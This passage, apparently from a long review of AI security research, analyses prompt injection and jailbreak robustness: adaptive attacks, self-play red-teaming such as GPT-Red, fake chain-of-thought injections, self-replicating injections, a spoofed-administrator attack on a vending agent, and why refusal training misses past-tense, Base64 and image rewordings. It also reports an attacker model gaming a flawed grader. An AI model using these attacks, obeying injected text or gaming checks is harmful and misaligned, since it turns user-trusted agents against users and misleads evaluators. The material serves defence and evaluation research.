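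The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they think a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary hardware isn't secure, and that a test should measure the defence rather than the attacker's resources. The search attacks didn't need enormous computing power, so the lack of a limit isn't a serious objection to their results. In the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

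The feedback given to the attackers is harder to justify. The search attacker received the agent's output and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. For some defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker's score depended on the probability that the defended model assigned to the target words, which a commercial service may not reveal. This attacker also received the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out whether any agent read it.

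That stranger can, however, open an account with the same product and practise there, at least until the company notices. Inside knowledge did help against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious actions that recur. The search attacker beat it 76% of the time on a Llama model without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details. The contestants weren't told which defence they faced, if any, and still broke every challenge, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

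Some of the targets were also old or small by the standards of commercial models, and the results for GPT-5 Mini suggest that this made them easier to attack. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest of the four models to attack, and with Spotlighting added, the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios. The researchers believed that a larger search budget would have produced a high success rate there too, but they didn't test this.

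These objections make the results a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Even so, the static scores overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the static attack, but the search succeeded against it in three-quarters of the scenarios.

### Adversarial training on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive tests of a model in public use. Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of automated attackers against successive versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, the attacker controls an email that Gemini reads, and tries to make Gemini send out private information about the user. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections that these attackers had found, so that it would ignore them and carry on with the user's request.

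The training made attacks less successful but did not stop them. Shi and colleagues also found that several other defences worked well against fixed injections but much less well once attackers adapted. They found, too, that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

Independent tests suggest that the gain was limited. The search attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* and contestants in the second Gray Swan competition both broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. The training may still have made attacks take more effort, because the versions may have differed and nobody ran the search on a Gemini 2.5 Pro without the training. Damianakis and Psounis cite later, better results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but an attacker restricted to one effective technique still broke that model in most scenarios.

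### Models released in 2026

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates the results by setting, number of attempts and whether outside safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts without outside safeguards. The model was much easier to attack when it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended thinking on.

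| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 79% of scenarios after eight attempts. The actual rate was no higher after 200, so the scenarios must have differed greatly in difficulty, and attackers never succeeded in about a fifth of them. The safeguards helped, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

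Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each scenario allowed 200 attempts. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the result is far stronger, because attackers failed in more than 99% of scenarios even with 200 attempts at each.

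Claude Opus 5 followed in July. According to The Decoder, attacks on it as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones attackers might use, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Fifteen attempts is a small number. If every attempt in every scenario were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would grow to about 24% after 200. It would grow less if a few scenarios accounted for all the successes, and more if the attacker learned from its failures. Contestants in the second Gray Swan competition made roughly 300 attempts per scenario and broke about a third of the Claude Opus 4.5 scenarios.

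The September releases continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran this test on Mythos, so those safeguards can't explain the result. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share weights and differ in safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

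When a safeguard flags a request to Fable, the system can send it to a fallback model, so tests of Fable measure the model and its safeguards together, and sometimes the fallback too. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback. An attacker who triggers the safeguard on purpose may therefore face an easier target, and retraining Fable alone wouldn't fix that.

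Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. However, in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Damianakis and Psounis mention a side effect of injection training involving text pasted in by the user, and this may be the same effect.

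## Training attacker and defender together

The attackers that broke these trained defences could keep revising their attacks after the defender's training had ended. Self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other simultaneously, so the attacker keeps revising its attacks as the defender changes, and the defender trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. In its paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI presents this as a remedy for overfitting to small, fixed collections of attacks.

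### One model in two roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a short description of a request. Some requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files. Others are harmless but look similar, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

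As the attacker, the model rewrites a request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without access to the original. Each role can reason before it writes, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role. A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

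The defender's reward has two parts. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
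| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |

The attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the opposite sign, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker is therefore rewarded both for getting a harmful answer and for tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request, so the defender gets practice at avoiding both mistakes. One drawback is that the defender gets a lower reward for a careful, harmless answer to a harmful request than for a flat refusal.

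Both roles also earn a small reward for following the required format. The attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so that the defender still sees both kinds. After each batch of games, reinforcement learning updates their shared weights using the rewards from both roles.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because of a theorem about its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The theorem concerns a simpler game in which a reward model gives every exchange a score r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At an equilibrium, every possible prompt y satisfies

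r(y, π_D*(y)) ≥ 0

where π_D* is the defender's equilibrium strategy. A score of 0 or more counts as safe.

To see why this holds, let V be the average score at the equilibrium. The theorem assumes that a bare refusal scores 0, so if V were below 0, the defender would gain by refusing everything. If some prompt produced a score below V, the attacker would gain by sending it every time. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, so V is at least 0 and no prompt can push the score below V, even one that the attacker has never sent.

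This guarantee is stronger than any that testing on a list of attacks could give, but it depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. The guarantee also requires that no possible prompt would work better for the attacker, whereas a real attacker stops improving when its training no longer finds better prompts. Training can therefore appear to reach an equilibrium while successful attacks remain undiscovered.

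For a prompt that the attacker never sends, the theorem limits only the defender's average score, even at a true equilibrium. The defender could answer such a prompt harmfully one time in ten and still satisfy the theorem. If a harmful answer scores −1 and a good one scores 1, its average would be 0.8.

Liu and colleagues accept that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach. The game they train on also has rewards that the theorem's game lacks. The theorem is better read as a reason to try self-play than as a guarantee about the resulting model.

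The experiments compare self-play with training only one side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, even when it started from a thousand different requests. The self-play attacker's prompts were 21.8% more diverse by a measure based on similarity of meaning. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, the self-play defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. Adding private reasoning made the attacks 45.3% more diverse and reduced over-refusal.

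These figures support training both sides together, but they are relative gains and do not show how many attacks still succeed. WildJailbreak is also only a static test.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

GPT-Red applies self-play on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing as it spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and calls this the largest documented training run for safety. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In Self-RedTeam, the same model attacks and defends, so the finished chatbot has practised writing attacks. GPT-Red is a separate model from the defenders, and OpenAI keeps it internal so that outsiders can't use the skills it has learned.

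Self-play on this scale needs many scenarios, and OpenAI made most of them from tasks it already used to train ordinary abilities, like searching the web, reading a calendar or fixing software. When the defender calls a tool, the program pauses the task and lets GPT-Red edit part of what the defender is about to read, such as the body of an email, a region of a web page or a local file. The defender then continues the task. As OpenAI adds ordinary tasks for newer models, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

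The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker might control. It can change a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will edit. In some scenarios, it has to put the attack in an image. For example, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a web address for sending out stolen data.

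Direct injections use simpler scenarios. A higher-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break that rule. A smaller part of the training covers jailbreaks, in which GPT-Red might steer a conversation from fixing software to writing malware.

### A round of GPT-Red's training

Each round begins with a scenario, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting an agent to delete a folder or send out a password. GPT-Red has a computer terminal and a tool that sends a draft attack to the defender and returns the defender's response. The tool can also return feedback from judge models and the probability the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red can revise the draft and send it again, or write a program that tests many variants at once.

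OpenAI tested the value of this feedback with an attacker that had no special training. With the same number of queries, the attacker broke more scenarios when it could see its earlier results than when it made every attempt independently. The gap grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red learned to use the tool in ways that resemble ordinary hacking. In one example, it worked out a four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. There are 10,000 such PINs, so someone who can halve the range with each question needs at most 14 answers, and an assistant can give away its PIN this way without stating it.

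When GPT-Red stops revising its attack or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The program discards the drafts and checks whether the final attack is valid, and an invalid attack gets no reward. Without this check, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things that a real attacker couldn't, such as the format of a search tool's results. Some checks are ordinary programs and others use language models.

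For jailbreaks, the program also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It rejects requests to translate or reformat harmful text that the attacker supplied, because the reply would give the attacker nothing new.

The program then inserts the valid attack and lets the defender finish. In an indirect injection, GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. If the defender gives up when it sees something suspicious, neither side gets a reward. This discourages over-refusal, but it means the game isn't zero-sum, so the theorem behind Self-RedTeam doesn't apply. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

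Finally, reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender, and another round begins.

### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

OpenAI's first self-play runs used one defender and often ended in mode collapse. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders, some of which were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. An attacker facing such a population gets more reward if it first probes each defender for its particular weakness.

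To check that this worked, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

That is some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied, but an attack can also fail to transfer because its wording is fitted to one model's weights, as the strings in Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment were. OpenAI's other evidence of variety comes from its researchers reading the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis's measure of technique coverage would test this more directly.

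The evidence that both sides should learn together is stronger. In smaller experiments, OpenAI compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender and improved it fastest. Later versions of this attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were more prone to mode collapse.

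### Fake chain-of-thought attacks

The best-known attack to come out of this training imitates a reasoning model's chain of thought, which the model treats as its own conclusions so far. If the model treats the imitation the same way, the attacker doesn't have to get the model to follow an outsider's instructions, because the model appears to have already decided what to do.

In OpenAI's main example, the defender runs a web search and GPT-Red controls one result. The result begins with plausible content, then imitates the defender's reasoning and concludes that a made-up policy requires a certain command. The defender refers to this reasoning as its own and runs the command, which sends out simulated user data.

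Early in training, the attackers relied on crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. They started using fake chains of thought later, after the defenders had learned to resist simpler attacks. This timing fits the idea that better defenders force attackers to find better attacks.

Self-play may have found the attack without help, but it probably wasn't the first to do so. OpenAI says the attack was new when an early version of GPT-Red found it, and that Ye and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time. However, contestants in Gray Swan's first competition had already used something similar.

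### GPT-Red compared with human testers

Other results from OpenAI's replica of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues help explain why GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios while human testers broke it in only 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. A good part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from being able to test and revise its attacks, and the rest comes from self-play training. OpenAI warns that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

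The benefit of self-play training is clearer on hard tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten scenarios in which to make a coding agent leak data, and let both learn from earlier attempts. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation that closely matched the real system, then sent its attack to the live agent with false information identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An outside attacker would have had to build a similar simulation or do without one.

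### Using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, then used the finished attacker to write attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Self-play had made the attacker strong, but it was no longer learning from its opponent when GPT-5.6 trained against it. GPT-5.6's training was therefore closer to ordinary adversarial training than the term "self-play" suggests.

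OpenAI kept some of the most useful test material out of training. It measured how often each attack in a set worked over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the data for agentic coding, where the model edits files and runs software. The table shows how GPT-5.6 did on these and other tests.

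| Test | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| Held-out exercise with indirect injections | GPT-Red, with access to the defender | under 4% of attempts |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | an attacker specialised in them | 4.1% of attacks |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | automated attackers | 11% to just under 50% |
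| Attacks saved from the 2025 competition | people | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

### Why the failure rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the type of attack. In a direct injection, the defender knows which messages rank above the attacker's, and the test scenarios resemble those used in training. In an indirect injection, the agent needs information from the same email or web page that carries the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted the same difference when OpenAI published its results in August.

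OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calculates the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender. The rate of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is therefore per attempt, while the 84% for GPT-5.1 is per scenario, so comparing them doesn't show how much safer the newer model is.

The held-out attacks produced the worst results largely because OpenAI chose them to be difficult. They came from the stronger half of a collection, so all of them had worked relatively often, whereas an average over all attempts includes many that would never have worked. A determined attacker makes the same selection by keeping what works. Resistance of 50% to 89% on such attacks is therefore a more useful warning than the 0.05% figure, though it overstates the risk from a typical attempt.

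The held-out datasets and domains add unfamiliar tasks. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in a search result may still follow them in a software project's files.

Some of the recorded failures are probably not real. OpenAI warns that errors and ambiguities in its tests can stop any model from reaching 100%. GPT-Red's predecessors learned to exploit these flaws. In one case, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese because the grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI later revised the direct-injection tests to make such exploits less common.

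The perfect score against human attacks comes from a static test that used attacks people wrote for earlier models. The held-out exercise is a better test of an attacker who adapts, since GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-Red's weights stayed fixed, and a version retrained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better.

### What a low failure rate means over many tries

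If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.05%, an attacker who makes a thousand tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^1000). An even chance takes about 1,390 tries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives newer figures for the same kinds of test. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. On indirect injections, resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The next table applies the formula to all these rates, but only as an illustration, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent and real ones seldom are.

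| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (indirect, before Astra) | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.21% (indirect, Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.05% (direct, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% (direct, Astra) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker using indirect injections who had an even chance of success after 18 tries now needs about 330 to have the same chance. That gives the developer more opportunity to notice the attack and block the account behind it.

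With indirect injection, an attacker can also make many attempts by publishing a single poisoned web page. If a thousand people's agents read the page and each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, about two agents would obey it on average. Blocking the attacker's account wouldn't help, because the attacker may not have one.

### The flywheel claim

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the start of a safety "flywheel". A more robust defender should force the next attacker to become stronger, and that attacker should produce better training data for the next defender. The small self-play experiments support this, as do the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained by extending the same approach. The share of queries in which an indirect injection succeeded fell about eighteenfold.

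The claim is only that joint training helps defenders keep up with attackers. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Seven months later, its GPT-Red paper still described robustness as "far from solved".

GPT-Red supplies both the training data and much of the test, which is the main weakness in the evidence. If GPT-Red never tries a certain strategy, the defender gets no practice against it, and GPT-Red's part of the test won't reveal a failure to resist it. Holding out some of GPT-Red's attacks for testing doesn't fix this, because they come from the same attacker. GPT-Red also began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the attacker and the defenders may share blind spots.

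Astra's scores on the automated tests that OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6 show that defenders have improved against this kind of attack. To show that attackers and defenders keep driving each other to improve, OpenAI would also need a new attacker that regularly breaks Astra, and then a new defender that resists it.

A defender that blocks almost every attack could also slow the attacker's learning, because the attacker would get almost no rewards to learn from. GPT-Red's population of older models can help by providing easier targets, as the weak defender did for RL-Hammer. But an attacker that learns mostly from its successes against older models may not discover what would work on the newest one.

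### Jailbreaks, long conversations and images

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that build up over several turns, and images. GPT-5.6's results suggest that this mattered. On OpenAI's older test of injections through search and function calls, resistance rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On its test of jailbreaks over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and called the results directional. Still, the results don't suggest that training against injections also protected the model from jailbreaks.

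Astra resisted jailbreaks better after OpenAI added new kinds of robustness training. In one test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a set budget. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it used. Astra's improvement is therefore better evidence of general robustness than another good score against GPT-Red would be.

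A second test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused most of these too. But OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, and comparing Astra with them overstates its advantage.

The jailbreak tests ran without the extra filters that protect the public product. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so its greater safety doesn't seem to come from refusing more often.

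### Self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its attacker model, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that spread much like a computer worm. These make an agent perform a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The discovery also shows that an attacker model still needs some input from people.

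In the simplest case, an email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did both, so its reply passed the instructions on to the next reader. In another simulation, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations. Its published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, but they do not show the injection spreading from agent to agent.

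The company had found these attacks in June, during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, the researchers gave the attacker the additional goal of making the model repeat the injection where others could read it. The attacker then found ways to do this in email and file systems. In a more complicated case involving the messaging service Slack, the attacker was GPT-5.5 running in a coding tool, not a model trained in the style of GPT-Red.

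OpenAI has since added self-replication to its attacker's training goals, and expects future models to resist it better because they will have trained against it. Training attacker and defender together can address a threat like this once it is among the attacker's goals, but in this case people had to think of the goal first.

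## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

OpenAI could train its models against self-replicating injections only after somebody had thought of them. The general argument against relying on adversarial training starts from cases like this one and has four premises:

1. Developers train a model on a finite number of attacks, which belong to a finite number of classes.
2. There is no limit to the inputs that people can send it.
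3. Attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the training data.
4. The refusals that a model learns from its training data need not extend to those inputs.

If all four are true, training on known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

Training data is finite, and attackers can choose inputs it doesn't cover, although finding ones that work takes effort. People disagree about how far refusal extends to unfamiliar inputs, and only experiments can settle that. The finiteness of the data is weak evidence that refusal will fail on new attacks, because models learn almost everything from finite samples. For example, a model trained on a million sums can often add two numbers it has never seen together.

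The words "need not" also make the conclusion weak. They mean that there is no guarantee, which some mathematical results also support, but not that a trained model will fail in practice. For it to fail, there must be harmful requests it doesn't refuse, and attackers must be able to find them with reasonable effort. This second condition is easier to meet for refusal than for arithmetic, because attackers look for the exceptions. Getting 99.9% of cases right is enough for a model to be useful at addition, but a model that refuses correctly at that rate will still fail against someone who can try ten thousand inputs.

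### Why refusal gives out

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two mechanisms that researchers have used ever since. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that brings these aims into conflict. For example, the attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, and once it has written the phrase, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

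The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them (seven requests) when the prompt used the enthusiastic opening, and 6% (two requests) when it used a neutral greeting instead. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked 25% of the time, while the reversed rules never worked. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests that the conflict itself matters, not just the extra text.

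The other mechanism is mismatched generalization. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model learns abilities that its refusal training didn't cover. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 and complied with 34% of them, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 was therefore more vulnerable to this attack because it was more capable, and Wei and colleagues expected this to happen again. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, but that a successor might.

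More varied training data can help with mismatched generalization, because the model learns to refuse harmful requests in more forms. It helps less with competing objectives. Wei and colleagues trace these to the training objective, which rewards safe replies but also penalizes the model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Training on more attacks does not remove that trade-off.

Anthropic's Claude v1.3 is an early example of a model that resisted a known attack but remained vulnerable to others. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. In a test of 32 harmful requests, a popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which refused even a harmless request framed in the same way. But Claude complied with 38% of the requests when they were encoded in Base64, and at least one of 28 attacks worked for every request.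 Claude seems to have learned to refuse the role-play framing without learning to recognize whether the request inside it was harmful. The researchers had no version of Claude without the role-play training to compare it with, so that training may still have helped a little against other attacks.

### Rewording a request that the model already refuses

Refusal has also failed on changes much smaller than role play or encodings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done the same things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. Given one past-tense version of each, it complied with 57%, and given twenty versions, it complied with at least one for 88% of the requests. The last figure was 65% according to a second judge model,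 so some of the successes may be judging errors, but errors can't explain most of the increase from 1%.

Questions about the future worked less well. GPT-4o complied with 61% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 5%, compared with 53% when the requests were in the past tense. This may be because the training data contained more harmful requests about the future, or because the models treated questions about history as harmless, but the researchers could not tell which.

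They also compared the past-tense questions with a known attack that uses strings GCG had optimised on Vicuna. The table shows the success rates according to the stricter judge.

| Model | GCG strings prepared on Vicuna | Past-tense questions, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 65% |

GPT-4o, the newer model, was almost immune to GCG, the known attack, but if anything more vulnerable to the unfamiliar one. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o against GCG's attack strings, or strings fitted to Vicuna may transfer badly to it. In either case, a developer who tested only with GCG would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was robust to attacks.

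Developers can easily fix this weakness once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data. They then tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests and measured how often they refused harmless questions about similar topics.

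| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate, 20 tries per request | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training generalized to harmful requests whose past-tense versions were not in the training data, but the data did include other past-tense requests, so the attack strategy was not new. The model that resisted the attack completely also refused more than a fifth of the harmless questions. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off.

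*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested models with natural questions that used no jailbreak trick. The researchers started from 100 harmful questions. A model without safety training wrote up to a hundred answers to each, and GPT-4o then wrote ten questions that would lead to each answer, producing about a thousand related questions for every original. The researchers never asked for jailbreaks and didn't use the tested model's replies to improve the questions.

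GPT-4o refused all 100 originals. For 89 of them, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the thousand related questions. Simple paraphrases were enough for 67. On average, about 36 of the thousand related questions drew a harmful answer, so GPT-4o's safety training worked on more than 96% of them. The average is the better guide to how often ordinary users will come across a harmful answer, but the 89% matters more for someone who wants one particular answer, because they need only one success.

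The 89% figure is also more sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand, about 63% of the originals would show at least one false success. But that error rate would add an average of only one false success per original, and the researchers counted 36. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, success rates fell as the related questions became more similar to the original, as one would expect if refusal is most reliable close to the training examples.

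The experiment also accidentally revealed another gap in GPT-4o's training, which had taught it to refuse one kind of task but not the reverse. The model refused to answer the harmful questions, but when shown harmful answers, it wrote questions to fit them.

### The same meaning in a different structure

If a related question asks for slightly less than the original, answering it is not always a mistake. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, avoid this problem by keeping the meaning fixed. By their definition, a model's safety generalizes across structures if a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every version with the same meaning. They sent models the same instructions in one message or spread over several, in different languages, and as text or as pictures of text. The table shows how often some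 of the models gave harmful answers to the English versions.

| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |

The scoring was lenient, counting any reply that the judge rated above zero as a success, but the same rule applied to every structure. No structure was the safest for all the models. In the part of the study that compared split requests with single messages, 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked only over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single one. Testing only the structure that looks most dangerous therefore doesn't show that the others are safe.

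To test whether the unfamiliar structure was the problem, Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction before answering it. If GPT-4o refused the rewritten instruction, the system refused the original. On the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, the rewriting cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. Because the rewriting didn't change the model's weights, GPT-4o must already have been able to recognize most of these requests as harmful in a familiar form, which is good evidence for mismatched generalization. The attacks were static, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could mislead the rewriting step.

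### What has changed in newer models

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced. Developers have also had time to add past-tense questions, encodings and pictures of text to their training data. A current model's refusal of a harmful question phrased in the past tense is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an attack that nobody has published.

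Tests on attacks that the developer kept out of training are more informative. GPT-5.6 still failed against many held-out attacks, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors against held-out jailbreak attackers. Refusal seems to extend much further beyond the training data than it did in 2024, but developers still find measurable gaps.

### If new jailbreaks are made of old parts

One reply to the argument is that attackers will keep producing new jailbreaks, but most of these will recombine old strategies. Even if the possible inputs are unlimited, there may be only a modest number of ways to get around a rule. If a model learned to resist each of them, it might also resist attacks that combine them, so developers would have a limited number of strategies to train against.

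Suppose a developer knows 20 strategies, and attackers use one, two or three at a time. The number of possible combinations is

C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) = 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The single strategies make up only 1.5% of the total. If resistance to the parts carries over to the combinations, training on that 1.5% takes care of the rest. If it doesn't, a developer who trains on single strategies has left out 98.5% of the attacks.

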